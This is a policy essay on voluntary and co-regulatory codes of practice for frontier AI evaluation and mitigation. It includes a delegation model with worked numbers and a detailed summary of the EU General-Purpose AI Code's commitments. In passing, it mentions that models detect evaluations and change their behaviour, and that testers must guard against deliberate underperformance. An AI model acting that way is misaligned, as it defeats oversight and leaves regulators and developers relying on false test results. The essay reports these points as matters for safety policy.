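# Voluntary codes of practice as a way to set evaluation and mitigation standards for frontier AI

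## What a code of practice is and which ones exist for AI

A code of practice is a written set of commitments on how to do something, which companies choose to sign. Since 2023, governments, expert groups and companies have produced at least seven for artificial intelligence (AI). Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Lawmakers who want those models tested and made safe can rely on a code or write the technical rules into law.

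Suppose a legislature wants every company to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release. If a statute lists the tests, each change to the list needs another vote, and the right tests change within months as models become too capable for the old ones and people find new ways to misuse the models. The legislature could instead delegate, which means leaving the content of the rule to someone else, in this case people who can revise the list quickly. Many of them will work for the companies that have to pass the tests, because much of the expertise is there. A legislature that delegates has to decide who should write the tests and in what kind of document.

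A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In one kind, an uplift trial for biological weapons risk, people with basic scientific training attempt a task on the way to making a dangerous pathogen. Some have the model's help and some have only ordinary tools, and experts compare the results. If the model's help makes a large difference, the company needs a mitigation, which is a safety or security measure that lowers the risk. It might add a filter that blocks answers on growing pathogens, or tighten security so that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter. A safety framework is the company's own document that sets out which risks it tests for, at what level of risk it acts, and how.

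Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for a model that gives novices meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reaches this threshold needs security controls during development and robust safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. Anthropic's corresponding threshold is a model that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. Cohere's framework is about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and METR's summary of it lists no biological threat.

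Even companies that test for the same danger have not agreed on how much help from a model is too much. They also keep revising their limits. Google DeepMind's framework had reached version 3.0 little more than two years after the first company framework appeared.

### Five places to keep a standard

If the bioweapons test is in a statute, the legislature writes it and only the legislature can change it. A company that skips the test breaks the law, and a regulator or prosecutor can take action against it. But lawmakers rarely go into that much detail. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework, including the thresholds it chooses for identifying catastrophic capabilities.

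A legislature can also empower an agency to write binding rules, as the US Congress did for aviation safety. The agency drafts the rule, usually after public comment, and can amend it without a new vote by the legislature. Ignoring the rule has much the same consequences as ignoring a statute. The agency needs staff who understand the subject well enough to write the test and have enough time to keep rewriting it.

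European product law often relies on harmonised standards. A European standards body writes the technical text at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, through committees on which industry engineers are heavily represented. The same body revises it. Once the Commission has cited the standard, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume they meet the law unless someone shows otherwise. A company may legally disregard the standard, but it must then show in another way that it meets the underlying legal duty.

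A code can also rest on a legal duty. Among the main AI codes, only the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts wrote it in a process run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office can start a revision. Signing is optional, but the duties in the EU's AI Act are binding, and a company that refuses to sign must still satisfy the AI Office that it meets them. Those duties and their penalties are the code's legal backstop, and they also apply to a company that signs the code and then breaks it. This arrangement is usually called co-regulation.

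A code without legal backing is self-regulation, in which companies set and police their own rules. A government may host the signing and may even draft the text, but each company decides what its promise means and whether to keep it. A company that ignores the code loses some reputation and perhaps some goodwill among ministers, but faces no other penalty unless it also breaks a law, such as a ban on misleading customers.

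Both kinds of code are called voluntary, which causes a lot of confusion. A company that withdraws from the EU code must still comply with the AI Act, whereas one that abandons a summit pledge usually faces only criticism in the press.

### The AI codes from 2023 to 2026

| Code | Drafted or convened by | Signers | Evaluation and mitigation | Legal backstop | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
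| White House commitments (July 2023) | White House, with the companies | Seven companies at first | Security testing before release; protection of model weights | None | Independent experts do part of the testing |
| G7 code of conduct (October 2023) | G7 governments | No signing; open to any developer | Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life | None | The OECD publishes companies' reports on themselves |
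| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | UK and South Korean governments, with the companies | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; hold a model back if mitigations fall short | None | Outside evaluators "as appropriate" |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | Independent experts, convened by the AI Office | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others; Meta declined | Evaluate and mitigate systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) | AI Act | AI Office |
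| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | White House | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls and monitoring | None | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | French presidency | Ten companies and six governments on the first day | Build a common evaluation framework; be able to shut models down | None | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |
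| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Ditchley Foundation, with company staff and others | No list of signers | General values, such as caution at the frontier | None | None |

The series began on 21 July 2023, when seven companies made a deal with the Biden administration based on the principles of safety, security and trust. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, asked whether the United States had got ahead of everyone else, since the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The companies promised to test their systems before release, with independent experts doing some of the testing, but they did not specify a level of danger at which they would hold a model back.

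The G7 governments followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct from their Hiroshima process, a round of talks on AI named after that year's summit. Its eleven actions include that developers should test their systems both internally and through independent outsiders, consider chemical and biological risks among others, fix the problems they find, and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. This code too does not define what level of risk counts as dangerous.

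The Seoul commitments of May 2024 filled that gap, at least on paper. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, companies undertake to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

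Each company also largely defines the promise for itself. Governments contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". A company must explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by stating that. Because the science is still developing, companies may change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons. This is sensible if the right tests change within months, but a company under commercial pressure could just as easily use it to weaken its own standards.

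Sixteen companies signed at first. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported, the last two of them Chinese.

The Frontier AI Safety Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal described it as voluntary, with room for federal legislation later (*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026).

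The Paris Call is partly a plan to write a standard later. Its signers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publishing non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and building a public repository that could hold test protocols. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use before release. They make a much weaker commitment on outside testing, promising to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could read this as allowing it to keep its current practices.

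Signers of the Paris Call also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The effect of this commitment depends on whether a country has such standards. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the declaration as lacking teeth.

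Published versions of the Paris Call differ in both signers and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the host's own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. The Canadian page says the statement was still open to new signers, so the changes to the list probably have an innocent explanation. Because no court will enforce the declaration, no one has had to settle which text the companies agreed to.

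The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are the furthest of the seven from a technical standard. They grew out of a September meeting between King Charles and AI leaders in Scotland, followed by confidential talks that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran with participants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Two of the ten principles summarised in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. Both are too general for an engineer to derive a bioweapons test from them, and the drafters did not intend one. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

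The Dumfries House Principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism, as *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) points out. Company staff helped shape the text, which is weaker than a company binding itself to it. Some coverage still implied a firmer commitment. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (The New Statesman, 2026), published in a Ghanaian newspaper, reported that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had agreed to the principles.

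### Four tests of performance

A code can do well on one of four tests and badly on another: whether companies sign it, whether they comply with it, whether they act differently than they would have without it, and whether harm falls.

The number of companies that have signed a code is the easiest thing to measure about it and probably the least informative, because a code that requires little can attract many signatures. It matters more which companies have not signed. For example, a frontier model code without Google's and Meta's signatures leaves out two of the companies that build these models.

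The Seoul commitments show why compliance is hard to judge. The original signers agreed to publish their frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025. Ten months after the summit, METR's list included frameworks from twelve of the signers, who by then numbered twenty. Eight of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting development, and nine contained capability thresholds. Anyone scoring compliance has to decide whether publishing any framework is enough or whether it must have the promised contents. Even under the stricter reading, a framework without capability thresholds may still comply, because the commitments also allow companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk.

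A company can comply fully with a code that has not changed its conduct. Anthropic, for example, published its framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments, so the framework is not evidence that the commitments work. Showing that a code changed conduct requires a comparison, for instance between companies that signed and similar companies that did not, or between the same companies before and after signing. Comparing signers with non-signers can mislead, because the companies that sign may be the ones that were already careful.

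Lawmakers ultimately care about harm, but for the gravest risks it is nearly impossible to measure directly. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack is likely under a good code, but quite possibly also under a bad one or none. Researchers can count more common harms, such as fraud or computer intrusions, but many things besides a code affect those numbers. For rare disasters, they need more indirect evidence, such as whether safeguards hold when skilled testers try to get past them.

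## The theory of delegating rules to the regulated industry

Because the gravest harms are hard to count, much of the argument for and against codes rests on theory. Most of that theory starts from what economists call the delegation problem, in which a principal has the authority to make a decision, but an agent knows more about the matter and wants a slightly different result. Here the principal is a legislature and the agent is an AI company, which knows its model better than any legislator does. The company also wants somewhat weaker safeguards than the public does, because it pays for the safeguards while other people bear much of the harm.

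The economist Bengt Holmström analysed the problem in 1977. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes his model, in which a principal can use an agent's knowledge only by giving the agent discretion, and the agent then bends the decision in its own favour. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well and can only decide beforehand which choices to allow.

### A worked example

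Suppose the stringency of a model's safeguards is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The right level, t, is very low for a harmless model and high for one that could help a novice make a pathogen. It is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the company knows it. Society's loss is the squared distance between the actual stringency and t, so a miss of 4 is four times as bad as a miss of 2.

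The legislature could write 5 into a statute. That is the best single number, but it can be off by as much as 5 in either direction. If a quantity is spread evenly over a range, its average squared distance from the middle is the square of the range's width divided by 12, which here is 100/12, or about 8.33.

Or the legislature could leave the choice to the company, which always picks t minus 2. (The example allows levels below zero to keep the sums simple.) The loss is then always 4, the square of the company's bias. This is less than the statute's average loss of 8.33, because the statute is sometimes wrong by much more than 2. Delegation remains better as long as the company's bias is below the square root of 8.33, about 2.9.

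A third possibility is a statutory floor of 2, with the company free to choose anything above it.

- If t is above 4, which happens 60% of the time, the company wants more than 2 anyway. The floor changes nothing and the loss is 4.
- If t is below 4, the company would like to go under 2 and cannot, so it stays at exactly 2. The values of t in this range run from 0 to 4, with 2 in the middle, so the average loss is 16/12, or 1.33.

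The overall loss is 0.6 × 4 plus 0.4 × 1.33, or 2.93, which is less than under either the statute or free choice.

A floor of 2 is also the best floor for a company with a bias of 2. Ball and Gao give the general condition that the limit should be what the principal would choose if it knew only that the limit was constraining the agent. Their agent wants too much of something, so their limit is a ceiling, but the same reasoning applies to a floor. A floor f constrains the company whenever t is below the sum of f and the bias. The average t in that range is half that sum, which equals f exactly when f equals the bias. Floors of 1 and 3 would give losses of 3.10 and 3.17.

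| Company's bias | Statute fixed at 5 | Company chooses freely | Company chooses above the best floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.33 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 8.33 | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 8.33 | 9.00 | 5.40 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 16.00 | 7.47 |
| 5 | 8.33 | 25.00 | 8.33 |

With a bias of 3 or 4, free choice is worse than the statute, but choice above a floor is still better than the statute. With a bias of 5, the company never wants to go above the floor, so the result is the same as under the statute.

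But the floor of 2 doesn't change the protection for the most dangerous models. If t is 9, the company picks 7 with or without it. The floor helps only with models that need little protection, where it stops the company from picking anything below 2.

Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that a simple limit of this kind is the best rule when the two sides' preferences are close enough. According to Ball and Gao, Melumad and Shibano found in 1991 that a simple limit can fail when the agent's bias changes a lot with the circumstances. The principal may then do better to offer only two options. This could matter for AI because the most capable models are probably both the most dangerous and the ones whose safeguards cost the most revenue. A company's bias might then grow with t, and a choice between one light and one heavy set of safeguards might work better than a sliding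 scale.

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran applied similar reasoning to the US Congress in *Delegating Powers* (1999). Legislators weigh the effort of writing detailed policy themselves, and the errors they might make, against the risk of leaving it to an executive that may want something else. Congress tends to delegate more when a subject is technically difficult, which in the example makes the fixed statute worse. It tends to delegate less when the president belongs to the other party, which makes the bias larger.

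### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a company does what it has chosen to do. If a company announces t minus 2 and delivers one point less, its real bias is 3, and free choice produces a larger loss than a statute that everyone obeys. The legislature can set a floor without knowing t, but somebody has to be able to check that the company is above it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate the system, and that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. If models do this, the company may not know t accurately either.

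Ball and Gao extend the older models to the case where a company can find out t but has to pay for the tests. Discretion gives the agent a reason to investigate, since learning t is of little use if the law has already fixed the level. They find that when the bias is small, the principal does best to forbid the options around the one the agent would pick without investigating. A company with a bias of 2 would pick a level of about 3. If the levels around that are forbidden, a company that has not tested its model must settle for a level it dislikes. A rule that puts untested models under strict safeguards by default would work on a similar principle.

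The example also has only one company. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. A company's bias therefore depends on what its rivals do. When one cuts its safeguards, the others have more reason to cut theirs, and all of them can end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted. A floor that applies to every company is worth more here than in the example, and the companies may want it too. A code cannot provide that floor if a major competitor refuses to sign.

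A company's bias can also change over time. Suppose the loss is the square of the bias, and a company spends half its time with a bias of 1 and half with a bias of 3, because it is losing ground to a rival. Its average bias is 2, but the average loss is 5, compared with 4 if the bias were always 2. Legislatures also rarely know how large the bias is. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that when the principal's losses steepen quickly enough, it should set the same limit for every agent rather than tailor the terms. This is a reason to prefer a common floor to separate deals with each company.

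The most serious omission from this analysis is the risk of catastrophe. Under squared distance, weak safeguards on a model that can design pathogens count as no worse than equally excessive safeguards on a harmless one. Suppose instead that too little stringency counts nine times as much as the same amount of excess. The loss when a company with a bias of 2 chooses freely is then 36. The best fixed statute rises from 5 to 7.5 and has a loss of 18.75, so it is now much better than free choice at this bias, where previously it was worse. A floor with discretion above it is still the best arrangement, but by a small margin. The best floor rises from 2 to 6, and the loss is 16.8. The company's judgement then affects the outcome only when t is above 8.

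If the ratio is 16, the best floor is 8. The company never wants to go above that floor, so the floor alone determines the standard and delegation has no effect. Nobody knows the true ratio for frontier AI, but 16 seems low for a risk of mass casualties.

This does not imply that a legislature should write the whole test. The example varies only stringency, whereas real safeguards also differ in kind. Lawmakers can insist on a stringency of 8 without knowing which safeguards would achieve it, and may need the company's engineers to work that out.

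### Why companies sign

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubts that altruism explains much self-regulation, since shareholders and competitors punish managers who spend heavily on the public's behalf. But companies in the same industry share a reputation. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. In 1989 the American chemical industry started Responsible Care, a code on safety and the environment. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to want a code, but it also tempts each company to leave the work to the others.

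Companies may also sign a code to keep a law from passing. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that this can work because organising and pushing for legislation is costly for the public. If a law would be worth 5 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 3, companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily providing safeguards worth a little over 2, because a law would then add less than 3. If the campaign becomes harder and costs 4.5, they need to provide safeguards worth only a little over 0.5, and at a cost of 5 they need to provide none. Using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, Maxwell and colleagues also found that US companies cut toxic releases as the threat grew.

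A careful company may instead sign to show customers, investors and courts that it is careful. This works only if a careless company would find signing too burdensome, which usually requires that somebody checks compliance and that violations have consequences.

A code without checks can attract careless firms, because membership gives them some protection in court after an accident, when they can say they followed the industry's accepted practice. Economists call this adverse selection. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox recounts that dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme and cleaner firms another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox offers expulsion as a likely explanation, but four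 programmes are too few to rule out others.

These motives lead to different predictions for what happens when the threat of law fades.

Companies that signed to prevent a law can be expected to do less once a law seems unlikely, to accept a weaker code at the next revision, and in some cases to leave. Their effort could also fall if a law became certain, since restraint would no longer prevent anything. Companies that signed to show their quality would probably keep complying for as long as customers and investors care, and would welcome inspections. The code might even become a better signal of quality once the companies that joined for political reasons have left. Companies that signed to protect themselves from lawsuits or bad publicity would probably stay as long as they fear either, but comply less and resist both inspections and any power to expel them. Whether a company accepts outside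 checks is therefore a good clue to its motive.

In the United States, the threat of a federal law looked weak in the autumn of 2026. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither the president nor Congress was in a hurry to act on the industry's warnings. Two weeks later, the companies signed the White House Accord. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the steps in the accord. This is roughly what one would expect from companies with little to fear from Congress.

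But companies that only wanted to prevent a law would be unlikely to ask for one. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI that summer. They may want a law because they are racing each other and it would hold back their rivals as well. According to Lenox, some antitrust experts suspect that companies want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors.

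### Designs that combine law and self-regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate only if a company does not respond, first to a warning, then to fines, and finally to revoking its licence. They drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Companies cooperate at the persuasion stage because they know harsher penalties can follow. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. California's Senate Bill 53 resembles this but has no approval step.

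The enforcement pyramid depends on a regulator that notices violations and is willing to impose the severe sanctions at the top. Neither is certain with frontier AI. Shutting down one of the few leading developers would be so drastic that a company might not believe the threat.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described another approach, management-based regulation, in 2003. The law requires a company to identify its hazards, plan how to control them and check that the plan works, but does not prescribe the controls. Food safety law often works this way. Coglianese and Lazer thought it suited industries in which companies differ a lot and regulators find it hard to measure results. Both conditions fairly describe frontier AI. Coglianese and Nash (2006) wrote that there were relatively few empirical studies of such methods, even though their use was growing.

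In the worked example, management-based regulation makes a company find out t and write it down, but does nothing about the company's bias. The company can produce a thorough plan and still choose t minus 2. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, find this weakness in ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for AI. The standard requires a business to set objectives such as fairness and to assess impacts, but leaves all the technical detail to the business.

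The government would leave the details to licensed private regulators. It would decide what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. Private firms would then develop ways of achieving it, and the government would license those that can show their methods work. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The government would audit the regulators and could set rules for how they compete.

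The proposal responds to two problems. Governments cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough, which Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. If governments leave this work to standards bodies, industry engineers end up deciding political questions, which they call a democratic deficit. Nobody minded when a private institute wrote boiler standards in 1836, because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but people disagree about what makes an algorithm unfair. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such a regulator would oversee.

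Lawmakers have taken up versions of the idea. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verification organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court. A California bill to shield certified companies from liability failed. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI with other industries, arguing that Boeing alone would not decide whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly.

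AI Frontiers objects that in these schemes the developer usually chooses and pays its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. Rare harms pose another problem. A government can withdraw a licence from a private regulator that lets too much fraud through, but engineered pandemics are too rare to be used to compare regulators. For the rarest harms, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead. That requires expertise, and the government licensed private regulators because it lacked that expertise.

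### The positions on frontier AI

Supporters of self-regulation first point to industry's knowledge. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that an industry regulating itself has less of a knowledge problem than a government does, though it has other problems. President Trump defended the Accord on similar grounds, saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). At the same event, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made a recent congressional report on AI obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard, but noted open questions. The administration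 also cites competition with China. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the president did not want to give up the American lead.

The argument from knowledge is a good reason to let companies choose the details, but a much weaker reason to have no floor, since a legislature can set one without seeing t. And if outsiders can hardly examine the models, the auditors whom companies must hire under the Accord will struggle to examine them too. Hadfield and Clark point out that China already has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Those rules serve censorship as well as safety, but they make it hard to argue that regulation of any kind would let China win the AI race.

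Supporters of the European approach, a code under a law, want to use the company's knowledge while limiting its bias. This arrangement has the lowest loss in the worked example. Hadfield and Freedman similarly argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that private governance can do things that government cannot, but cannot replace it. The plans from the three company heads also lean towards this approach. Constantin found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body, but not on how much the US government should do.

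Critics of regulation can reply that the benefit depends on getting the floor right. With a bias of 2 and the original squared loss, any floor above 4 is worse than no floor, and a legislature that cannot see t may not know the bias either. This objection is much weaker if too little safety does far more harm than too much, because the best floor is then high. Critics on the other side worry that companies will have too much influence over the code and that a regulator may not dare to use the law behind it, which would in effect leave the companies regulating themselves.

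Others want binding rules and liability. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm is through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Unlike the other proposals, liability acts on the bias itself. If a company has to pay for all the damage its models cause, it should want safeguards close to t, and the legislature doesn't need to know t. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026.

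Liability works least well for the largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so damage beyond that amount does not affect its calculations, and compensation comes too late for the victims of a pandemic. AI Frontiers suggests compulsory insurance, which would put insurers' own money at risk and so give them a reason to inspect the companies they cover. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that private insurers cannot absorb catastrophic losses that strike many customers at once, and recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop. Taxpayers would then bear part of the risk, and companies and insurers would have less reason to prevent losses.

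Mandatory testing avoids the wait for a disaster, but somebody still has to decide which tests count and what result is good enough.

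## How the European Code of Practice divides the work between law and companies

In the European Union, four texts together determine which tests count and what result is good enough. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their systemic risks, and Article 56 provides for a code that sets out this duty in detail. The code's Safety and Security Chapter describes how to do the work, and each company's safety framework sets most of the thresholds.

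### From the statute to a company's threshold

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists four duties for providers, the companies that put a model on the EU market. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. The article doesn't mention biology, limit how much help a model may give a novice, or set any deadline in days.

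Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes that cover at least these duties. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the Office may invite all providers to help draw up a code, and academics, civil society groups and others may support the process. If the drafters had missed the 2 August 2025 deadline, or the AI Office had found the code inadequate, the Commission could have issued common rules. Companies therefore had a reason to help write a code they could accept, much as the threat of a law encourages self-regulation elsewhere.

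Before July 2026, the Commission could also approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", a phrase the AI Act did not define. The law that amended the Act that month, contained in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrote the relevant paragraph and removed this power.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting, wrote the Chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It requires every signatory to examine the risk of biological attacks and to define its own measurable levels of capability, called tiers, for that risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold, which OpenAI worded itself, is the kind of definition that could serve as a tier.

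### The ten commitments

A signatory first commits to write a framework, carry it out and keep it current. Besides the tiers, the framework must contain the safeguards each tier would require and an estimate of when the company will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The people responsible must approve the framework within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, and "no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market". The AI Office gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days of approval. The company then reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or its staff are not following it.

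The second commitment is to identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also consider a long list of other possible risks, from major accidents to concentration of power, but it decides which of them are systemic risks of its own model.

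The company then has to analyse each risk. Testers must work as hard to bring out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms during a test. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, for which the Chapter gives the example of at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The company may express the estimated risk as a range of probabilities or as a word such as "moderate".

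The rules on outside testing are stricter than those in any of the summit pledges. Both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. "Independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its own conclusions. One of the two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The earlier model can be one already on the market when the Chapter appeared in July 2025, if nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

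The other exception applies if the company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It may then go ahead without an outside test, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it had no external evaluator.

After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to a version with minimal safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

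The fourth commitment is to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. A signatory may develop, release or use the model only if it has decided that they are. If they aren't, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Meanwhile, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model "as necessary".

The Chapter's fifth commitment, on safety mitigations, lists eight examples but does not require any of them. They range from filtering a model's answers to limiting access to vetted users. The mitigations a company chooses must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as attempts to trick the model into answering forbidden questions.

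The sixth commitment, on security, is much more specific, probably because computer security is an older field than AI evaluation. At a minimum, the company must plan for insiders and for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to €1 million to spend. An appendix lists measures such as multi-factor authentication and 256-bit encryption, and a company may replace them with others that achieve the same objective. The minimum does not include foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million. The company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, so it has to judge for itself whether a government might try to steal its model.

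The seventh commitment requires a company to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the tests as well as the scores. The company normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

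The eighth commitment requires the company to say who is responsible for what. One way to comply is to have a board committee oversee systemic risk and to assign its monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and adds a checklist. The commitment also covers staff, budgets and a culture in which people can raise concerns.

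The ninth commitment replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with deadlines for an initial report on a serious incident. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
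| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Further reports follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that.

The last commitment is to keep records, some for at least ten years after the model's release. The company must also publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and without sensitive commercial information.

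### Who decides what

| | The AI Act fixes | The code fixes | The company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to examine | Systemic risks at EU level | Four compulsory risks and a method for finding others | Which other risks count, and the scenarios to study |
| Evaluation | A duty to test, including adversarially | Standards of rigour, access and expertise | The tests |
| Outside testing | Nothing specific | Required, with two exceptions | Which qualified evaluators to use |
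| Acceptable risk | A duty to assess and mitigate | Measurable tiers, a safety margin, a written justification | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is, what is acceptable |
| Safeguards | A duty to mitigate | They must withstand attempts to get round them | Which safeguards to use |
| Security | An "adequate" level | Minimum attackers to plan for; a list of measures | Whether to plan for stronger attackers; equivalent measures |
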